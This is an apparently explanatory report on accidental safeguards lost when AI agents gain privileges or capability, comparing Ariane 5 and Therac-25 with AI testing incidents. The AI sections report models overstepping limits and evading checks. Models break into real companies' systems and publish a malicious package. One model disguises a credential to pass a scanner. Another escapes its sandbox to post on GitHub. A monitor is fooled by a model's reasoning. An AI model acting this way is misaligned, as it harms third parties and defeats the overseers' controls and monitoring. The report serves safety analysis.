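# Accidental safeguards that disappear when AI agents gain broader privileges

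## What an accidental safeguard is

An accidental safeguard is a feature of a system that prevents a harm, though nobody added or maintains it for that purpose. A confusing menu can keep a clerk from wiping the customer database, and a slow copier can keep a thief from copying a whole archive overnight. Security plans don't list such features. They matter for AI agents because organisations keep giving agents wider access and stronger models, and either change can remove a protection that nobody knew was there.

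An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this loop in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person.

### How an agent gets its powers

In Anthropic's example, an employee asks Claude to submit photographed receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each one, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and files the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive.

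The model reads and decides, but on its own it produces only text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. For example, when the model writes a request to file a claim, the harness sends it. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also includes in the harness whatever lets an agent keep track of its work and resume it later. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails, such as a rule that Claude must flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Tools are the services the agent can use, such as email, a calendar or expense software. In Anthropic's example, Claude can read a receipt without tools but needs them to file it.

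Most tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act. The expense system will accept a valid token from an employee, an agent or a thief, so it matters a great deal what the token permits. One token may let its holder file claims, while another may also let its holder approve them.

User separation is another boundary. An operating system can keep people and programs in different accounts so that one cannot read or change what belongs to another. An agent with its own account may have access to very little, but one that an employee starts from their own account can usually access whatever the employee can. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a controlled exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like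 routine setup work. The prompt included a request to read the colleague's stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The user's credentials stayed outside it, where the agent could not leak them. A sandbox often limits network access to a list of permitted addresses, but the list can allow more than its makers expect. Cowork needed to reach Anthropic's own servers to work, so their address was on the list. An outsider showed Anthropic that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's documents through that address into an attacker's account.

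The last example is the rate limit, a cap on how many requests a system accepts in a given time. Engineers usually set one to hold down costs or to keep one busy customer from slowing the service for everyone else. Some set one to stop people from guessing passwords.

### Privileges and capability

Privileges are what the surrounding systems allow the agent to do, through accounts, credentials, tools and network access. Capability is what the model can do with those privileges.

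Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, divide the first of these further into "affordances", the resources and opportunities in an agent's environment, and "permissions", the authorisations to use them. An agent can't post to a social media site if it has no way to reach the site or lacks permission to publish there, so this report counts both affordances and permissions as privileges. Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to work on these outer limits first, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities are dangerous or at what level. That is sensible advice for someone who has to act now, but they also expect capability to keep rising, and with it the pressure to grant wider access, and they doubt that the limits will hold in the long run.

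Agents' privileges tend to grow. When Anthropic described its containment methods, it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 systems, 16 of which let users configure what an agent may access, and found that these settings drift toward broader access.

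A rise in capability is harder to see, because no setting changes. Suppose an agent has no password for a database, but an old configuration file on the same machine contains one. A weak model tries to connect, fails and reports the failure. A stronger model searches the machine, finds the file and connects. The agent could have read that file all along, and the database had been protected only because the weaker model gave up early. An upgrade can therefore change a model's persistence, meaning how long it keeps trying new approaches after earlier ones have failed. Once the stronger model has the password, its privileges have grown too. Security specialists call this privilege escalation, and joint guidance from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from four other countries lists it among the risks of agents.

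Real systems have behaved in this way. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". Its own models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes from machine learning research, including cases in which a system broke the constraints of its training environment and did what its developers had thought impossible. They chose the anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection shows that such behavior happens but not how often.

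### A rate limit that saves 9,400 records

In a hypothetical case, an agent has a credential for a company's customer database and is assigned to remove duplicate records. Through an error, it treats every record as a duplicate and starts deleting them, one per request. The server accepts at most 60 requests a minute, a limit that an engineer set only to avoid overloading it. An operator notices and stops the agent after 10 minutes, so the company loses 600 of its 10,000 records.

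Later the company buys a faster server, and the engineer raises the limit to 6,000 requests a minute. The same agent making the same error now deletes all 10,000 records in 100 seconds, more than eight minutes before the operator notices.

The number of records lost is the deletion rate multiplied by the time before someone intervenes, up to the total number of records. With 10,000 records and a 10-minute delay, the limit saves some of them only if it is below 1,000 requests a minute. At 60 a minute, the agent would have needed two hours and 47 minutes to empty the database, so even an inattentive operator would have saved part of it. The protection depended on both the limit and the operator. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that many security systems implicitly rely on people to notice anomalies, although human attention is limited and security work often happens under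 time pressure.

The same protection can disappear even if the limit stays at 60. Suppose the database also accepts a bulk command that deletes 200 records in one request, and the old model never used it. A more capable model, just as wrong about the duplicates, finds the command in the manual. It can now empty the database with fifty requests in under a minute. An engineer who checked the rate limit would still find it working correctly.

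### Three questions

An accidental safeguard is a feature that prevents a harm, though it wasn't put there to do so. No one owns it and tests it for that purpose, and no one would be told if it disappeared.

For the rate limit, the answer to each question is no. The engineer wanted to reduce the load on the server. Someone may well own the limit and test it, but the test checks whether the server can handle heavy traffic, so a higher limit on a faster machine passes. The engineer may announce the higher limit to everyone as an improvement, but nobody hears that the company has lost its protection against runaway deletion, because nobody had recorded that the protection existed.

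The words "this harm" matter in the definition because the same measure can be a designed safeguard against one harm and an accidental safeguard against another. Suppose an engineer sets a rate limit on a login page to stop password guessing. The limit is a designed safeguard against guessing: a measure put in place to prevent a stated harm, with someone responsible for keeping it working. If it also happens to slow an agent that is locking customers out of their accounts by mistake, it is an accidental safeguard against those lockouts. If the company then replaced the login page with one that prevents guessing by other means and needs no limit, it would keep the designed protection and lose the accidental one.

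An accidental safeguard can become a designed one. If an engineer realises what the old limit of 60 has been preventing, writes it down and arranges for people to be warned before they change it, the limit is a designed safeguard from that day. A measure that someone built against a stated harm can also disappear unnoticed, just as an accidental safeguard can, if it has had no owner since that person left.

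A feature counts as an accidental safeguard only if changing it, and nothing else, would cause a harm to occur or grow. Without this test, the definition would include too many of the countless background conditions behind every harm that fails to happen. For example, if an agent's computer is switched on only during office hours, that schedule counts only if the agent would otherwise have emptied the database overnight. The test is still hard to apply in advance, because someone has to think of the harm before asking what prevents it. As a result, people often recognise these features only after losing them.

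### Failures of another kind

A designed safeguard can also fail, and from outside the result may look the same as losing an accidental one. In July 2026, agents in a security test at OpenAI exploited a previously unknown flaw to get past controls the company had built to isolate them from the internet. Those controls had a stated purpose and people responsible for them. Human approval can fail more gradually. Claude Code originally asked its users for permission at each step, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93 percent of the requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of failure, but the company also found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The approval step was still a designed safeguard even as it weakened.

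An accidental safeguard differs from a control that people wrongly believe exists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the instructions told the model that it had no internet access. The connection was open, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the test environment knew. An accidental safeguard is a real barrier that nobody has any particular belief about. An engineer can find a missing barrier by testing for it, but an accidental safeguard goes unnoticed because it works.

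"Accidental safeguard" is a descriptive phrase, and security writers have no settled term for the idea. Some use the word "friction". Networking Nerd's blog post *Friction as a Network Security Concept* applies it to controls that make attackers more likely to give up early, but defenders create that friction on purpose. *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* (2026) uses "computational friction" for obstacles such as complex logins and CAPTCHAs. It warns that an agent may turn to a malicious source simply because that source is easier to read, so friction can steer an agent towards harm as well as away from it.

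Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense" in its tests, which was the configuration of the environment. The phrase refers only to the number of protections, whether or not anyone intended them. In this case, the protection was intentional.

The closest term is "assumption". OpenAI warns defenders against relying on assumptions about the speed, persistence or resources of human-led attacks. Many defences have depended on human attackers being slow or easily tired, though no defender made them so. Such assumptions are explicit in cryptography, where a proof of security specifies the mathematical problem that an attacker would have to solve. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that it is unclear what the equivalent could be for AI agents. The company with the customer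 database also relied on an assumption, that nothing could delete records faster than a person could notice, but it was not written in any document the engineer might have read before raising the limit.

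## Two failures before AI: Ariane 5 and Therac-25

Engineers lost safeguards of this kind long before AI agents existed. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself because of guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least one of the software faults responsible had existed harmlessly in an older machine. An official board investigated the Ariane 5 failure, but the Therac-25 accidents never had an official investigation. Two researchers assembled the standard account of them from lawsuits, letters and government files.

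### A number too large for 16 bits

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one stood by in case the other failed. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to one routine in the units' software.

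That routine aligned the unit before launch, while the rocket stood still on the pad. After lift-off its results meant nothing. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and no need for it, but the project kept the routine so that the two rockets would share the same software. It therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of the flight, with these results:

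1. The routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software held it as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for enormous values.
2. The software then converted the value to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 combinations, so this format covers only the whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.
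3. At 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the value in the standby unit was too large to convert. The processor raised an error, and the program had no instructions for handling it at that point.
4. The specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The standby unit did so, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
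5. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel and began to break up at 39 seconds, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The standby unit was meant to cover random hardware failures. It could not protect against a design error because it ran the same software and measured the same motion as the active unit. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the loss at about 370 million US dollars and a year's delay to the programme.

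### Why three variables had no check

The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause a conversion error. Every check takes processing time, and they aimed to keep the unit's computer at or below 80 percent of its capacity, so they protected only four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unchecked because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

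On Ariane 4, the rocket's path kept horizontal bias well below the limit of 32,768 for the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. Its inertial reference units failed about 30 seconds after lift-off. If the value had grown at a steady rate, an Ariane 4 would have needed about 150 seconds to reach the same limit, and the routine stopped after 40. The real growth was not steady, so this is only a rough estimate of the margin. Ariane 4's trajectory was an accidental safeguard, because its designers chose it to reach orbit and not to keep this value in range.

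Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed which variables to protect. But the Inquiry Board found no justification in the source code for leaving three of them unprotected, and concluded that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. It also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, so apparently nobody had calculated the margin that existed on Ariane 4.

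The partners also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board gives no reason for this. The tests followed the specification, so none of them put the unit through an Ariane 5 flight. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The project ran many simulations of the complete flight, but used a software model instead of the real units. It had originally planned to include the real units and dropped them in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified already.

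So nobody noticed until the rocket was destroyed. The Inquiry Board recommended that the programme identify "all implicit assumptions made by the code" about the values equipment would supply.

The board blamed errors in the software's specification and design. Le Lann argues instead that the mistake came earlier, when nobody listed horizontal velocity as a quantity that the rocket's environment would determine. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an overview of the expert debate, finds this argument compelling. Le Lann's reading is also more useful here, because a list of everything the software took from its surroundings could have revealed other dependencies, whereas a range check would have fixed only one variable.

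### The interlocks that AECL left out

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the usual current at a target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose. Leveson calls this the basic hazard of machines with two modes in *Medical Devices*.

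The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier built the Therac-20 with a French partner. The Therac-20 was based on an older model that worked without a computer, and it kept that model's hardware protection. Independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks kept the machine from firing in an unsafe state. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL gave much of this work to software in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware. AECL also reused some of the Therac-20's software routines, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing.

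One fault depended on how fast the operator typed. Operators often entered "x" for X-rays when they meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor back up to correct it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made it stop checking for edits after the first part of that time. If the operator finished the correction within the eight seconds, one part of the program registered the change and another did not. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at its X-ray settings.

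This happened on 21 March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in under a second. The display showed a dose far too low, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. A second patient received an overdose in the same way on 11 April and died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the error and found that it depended on fast editing. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained that he had to type quickly.

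Slow typing may have been an accidental safeguard, though nobody can show how many patients it protected. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents, and the operator had become faster with experience. Early operators had also complained that entering a treatment took too long, so before AECL installed the first machine, it let them copy existing values by pressing the return key. Leveson writes that this change played a part in several of the accidents.

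The evidence about the interlocks is much better. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, investigated a recurring problem with its Therac-20. Ever since the centre acquired the machine, it had blown fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would disappear for months. Borger found that certain unusual editing sequences caused it, and that the fault was the same one that had killed two people in Tyler, Texas. On the Therac-20, the fault was only a nuisance because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

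These interlocks were designed safeguards, and AECL knew that it was leaving some of them out, but nobody had recorded that the software depended on them. The company's safety analysis of March 1983 could not have revealed this dependence because it excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. In that analysis, AECL put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at one in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

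The Therac-20 evidence covers only the two Tyler accidents. A different fault caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A counter in the program could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. At zero, the program skipped its check of the turntable's position, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. Nobody established which software errors, if any, caused the other three accidents.

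AECL eventually added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. A clinic in Vancouver had already fitted its own extra interlock, which AECL called redundant. Leveson and Turner advise engineers to record the reasons for their design decisions so that nobody accidentally undoes them later.

### Whether a safety record transfers

Both organisations could point to long experience. The Therac-25 software itself, Leveson notes, worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. That experience belonged to a particular combination of software and surroundings. For the alignment routine, the chance of failure on any flight was

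P(failure) = P(value out of range) × P(failure if out of range)

On Ariane 4, the first factor was practically zero and the second was one. Their product was practically zero, so the flights went well, and no number of further flights would have shown that the second factor was one. On Ariane 5's trajectory, both factors were one.

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson concludes from Ariane 5 that software's safe use in another environment "provides no information about its safety in the current one". Leveson argues that safety depends on what the software does to the system around it, so nobody can assess it by looking at the software alone. Reused software may even be less safe than new software, because its designers made their decisions for a different system. RVS recounts a similar finding by Henry Petroski about the history of bridges, where failures often came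 when engineers extended a design after its first, cautious version had succeeded.

Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the software worked for the values those flights produced, so "no information" goes too far. Engineering standards also allow some credit for past service. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a European standard that recommends, at its two most demanding safety levels, a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment. The standard also calls for a record of even minor changes over that time.

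*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a more formal method for autonomous vehicles, which combines evidence from before and after a change so that a developer needs less new evidence to support a safety claim. The method assumes that the new context is at least as safe as the old one. That assumption would have been false for both Ariane 5 and the Therac-25, but an assessor could have accepted it in good faith in either case because nobody could see the fact that made it false. An operating record is therefore useful evidence, but how useful depends on knowing what produced it.

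*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) warns that changing a system's design, operation or environment can invalidate safety evidence in ways that aren't obvious. Developers have traditionally checked for this by hand. Leveson's practical advice, which is milder than the "no information" claim, is that engineers may reuse software but must first analyse its safety in the new system. Other industries include such a review in a procedure called management of change.

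### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that conventional software, such as operating systems and databases, has long behaved in surprising ways, and that a system can be unsafe even if a given component works correctly. Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 are fair precedents for AI agents in these respects, but their software did not look for another route when something blocked it.

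The Therac-20's software did not try to get around the circuits that blew fuses and stopped the beam, but an AI agent that cannot log in to a database may look for a password. A US regulator who worked on the Therac-25 case was confident that the added safety features would prevent further catastrophes, even if software errors remained. Restoring a barrier is less reassuring with an agent, because the agent might just find a way around it.

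Nobody can list everything an agent might try, whereas the Ariane engineers had narrowed the danger to seven variables and could have compared each one with the new trajectory. Simulations of the Ariane flight also reproduced the whole chain of events, while an agent may not do the same thing twice.

In both cases, the surroundings changed while much of the software stayed the same, which resembles giving an agent wider privileges. The two cases offer little evidence about what happens when a more capable model arrives and the privileges stay the same. The nearest parallel to that is the operator in Tyler, who had become quick enough to finish a correction in under eight seconds on a machine that had not changed.

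## An open internet connection in Anthropic's security tests

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can break into computers. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a machine on a simulated network. Irregular, a security firm, builds such exercises for several AI companies, including the ones in which Anthropic mistakenly told its models they had no internet access when they did. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had used the open connection to break into the systems of three real organisations.

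Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had ended in real break-ins. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In August it found a fourth incident, a single run from January.

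### The four incidents

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the four runs against one organisation. Its task was to find a user's name in the chat application of an invented company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then found a real company with nearly the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the company's website was real, but attacked it anyway, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account.

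During its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read a document about a Python package that someone at the target company would regularly install. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model published a harmful one under that name. PyPI removed it within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of them leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter that company's live database.

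An internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model searched for the target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's application. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut itself off from its target by giving the target a network address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command didn't work because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It eventually broke into a stranger's machine, read one person's private information and continued until it had used up its token budget.

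### What had prevented harm until then

The connection was open, so the network had prevented nothing, yet nearly all the runs were harmless. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports the incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500. Neither figure shows how often a model misuses an open connection, because nobody has published how many of those runs had one.

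The exercise itself probably kept most models from going outside it. A model that can reach its target has little reason to look elsewhere, and in three of the four incidents the model had lost its target or was making little progress against it. The clearest example is the research model, which worked as intended for its first 471 actions and turned to the wider internet only after the target machine had shut down. Irregular kept that machine running to make the exercise work, but the machine was also an accidental safeguard, because while it ran it protected other people's computers.

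The ability to give up would have been another accidental safeguard. Exit commands presumably exist to save computing time on hopeless tasks, but in January a working one would probably have prevented a break-in at a third party. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working exit command and a promise that using it carried no penalty. The model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

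The invented company names also offered some protection, as long as they matched nothing real. Irregular usually checks for this, but it missed a little-known domain. Someone could also register a name after it has been checked, so Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has said which earlier models had the open connection, or which of those left it alone, so the published accounts don't establish that earlier models were simply too weak to use it. The January run is some evidence against that explanation, since the oldest of the four models found the same way out as the research model did later.

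The break-ins did not take much skill either. According to Anthropic's July account, the models relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. But the break-ins did take persistence. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 spent more than 1,300 of its roughly 1,900 actions getting its package published. In each of the three runs that Anthropic analysed in depth, a limit of 700 actions would have stopped the model before it broke into a real company, even if someone had set the limit only to save money.

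Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected them. Irregular points out that a real attack is hard to spot in the logs of a hacking test, which are full of attacks anyway. Anthropic's first review missed the January run, which came to light only when staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the connection might have stayed open much longer.

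### A single layer of defence

Anthropic admitted on 31 August that the tests depended heavily on how the environment was configured, so one wrong setting was enough to leave the internet connection open. The filters that block hacking in its released models were off because they would have interfered with the test. Anthropic said it should also have had explicit limits in the prompt, a procedure for checking that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can step in during a run. It had mostly just run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

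In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic's July post suggests this happened because a test range in which everything is fictional may look low-risk, although the risk is low only while the models can't get out of it.

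More layers of protection help only if one mistake can't defeat several of them, and Anthropic found a case where it could. When it ran the Mythos 5 transcript past a monitor that reviews activity after the fact, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it also read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The filters for released models would have blocked all three July incidents, but they react to the opening instructions of any hacking exercise, so Anthropic could hardly have left them on during one. The live monitors Anthropic built after July to detect sandbox escapes caught the behaviour reliably.

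### The same test at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had done much the same thing. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were told to find hidden information in a simulated environment and that they had no internet access. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain. One model mistook the real website for part of the exercise, broke in through what appears to have been a basic weakness, and found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta disclosed a similar break-in, which it also attributed to a configuration error at Irregular, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

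Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue. It adds that the website lacked several common protections and that most leading models could easily break into it, so it sees nothing notable in any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. This argument is persuasive about capabilities, but an easy target doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company after recognising that it was real.

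### How the diagnosis changed

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that false information had led the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

By 31 August Anthropic was describing two faults in the models as well as the operational failure, and on 9 September it published the evidence. It called the first biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. It called the second recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

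The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only three results, about 1 percent, as real. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model often didn't address whether a result was real. Still, it had described 72 percent of the results as part of a simulation.

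Mythos 5's behavior in the replays is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Researchers went back to the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. It then said the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. An explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route, though it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 percent of those replays.

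Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission. It acted against the real website in about 69 percent of replays, and evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 percent, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.

The research model's behavior turned out to be less encouraging than it had looked in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had originally backed off, it backed off again within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

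Anthropic also built simulated tests to compare models. One was a capture-the-flag task with no solution within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malware or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. Another set of tasks required the model to probe or cross the boundary of a sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag test | Attempted sandbox escape |
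|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag test, but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Those results look more like an unusually bad result for Mythos 5 than steady progress. The sandbox results improve with newer models, although Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 was the most likely to attempt an escape doesn't fit its own figure for Sonnet 4.6. The models that decided they were in a simulation were right in this case. The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary conditions, because the automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour.

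Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but one of its training decisions directly concerned persistence. It trained one version of the model with tasks that rewarded it only for accepting that a legitimate obstacle made them impossible, and another version without these tasks. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

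### Operational failure or alignment failure

Some outside observers accepted the operational explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, written after the September report, describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls keeping tested models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures".

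They are right that an isolated environment would have been enough, and Anthropic agrees. A shared fault at one tester is also the simplest explanation for three companies having the same kind of accident within months. But it explains only how the models got out, not why Mythos 5 went ahead despite so much evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model also took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a British government test in which the internet was deliberately switched on.

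The operational explanation is more useful to someone running a test, because closing the connection works whatever the model is like. AISI (2026), the British institute that ran that test, likewise holds that test environments must prevent harm even if models misbehave. But most agents outside a laboratory need the internet to do their work, so the model's conduct matters much more there. Anthropic thinks behaviour this serious is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and its usual safeguards are on. However, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later reported cases that it rates as significantly less severe.

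### "You do not have internet access"

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The claim doesn't prohibit internet use. It saves the model some pointless attempts to connect while the connection is closed, but once the connection is open, the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat every real website as simulated. The instruction applies either way, so a model that finds a working connection has already been told not to use it.

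A clear statement of scope may not keep an agent within it. Anthropic tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when it had just read the reminder, but in only 55 percent after one intervening turn and 40 percent after three. It also went outside the stated scope of the simulated capture-the-flag task in most runs. In July Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in the first place. These results make that doubtful for Mythos 5, but less so for Opus 4.7, which responded well to being refused permission.

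Anthropic therefore also asks partners to cut off the internet by default and to check that it is off before every evaluation. A person told Semafor in August that Irregular had gone further by disconnecting all the models it tests, and that it didn't plan to reconnect any until it had a new process for containing them.

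## A shared package server at OpenAI

Anthropic's models got out through a connection that was open by mistake. OpenAI had closed the connection, but its models still got out because they kept trying where earlier models had stopped.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a much better method. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It instead followed the contest's rules, under which entrants post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then opened pull request 287, a public proposal to change the contest's code. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but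 other entrants had already copied the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

Earlier models gave up on the GitHub step. OpenAI says its previous models generally stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox limit. The sandbox was designed as a safeguard but had a hole in it, and the models' habit of stopping was an accidental safeguard that kept them from using the hole.

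The evidence for this is thin, because OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier models tried the task or for how long. OpenAI also doesn't separate two explanations, that the older models were less persistent and that they failed to find a weakness. A more persistent older model might still have failed. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology takes OpenAI to mean that the weakness itself was old, but OpenAI's wording supports only the claim that older models met the same obstacle.

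Few people could use the new model, and OpenAI was monitoring their sessions, so it caught this and similar behaviour. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from sending a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it through. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action alone. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

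### One server and one credential

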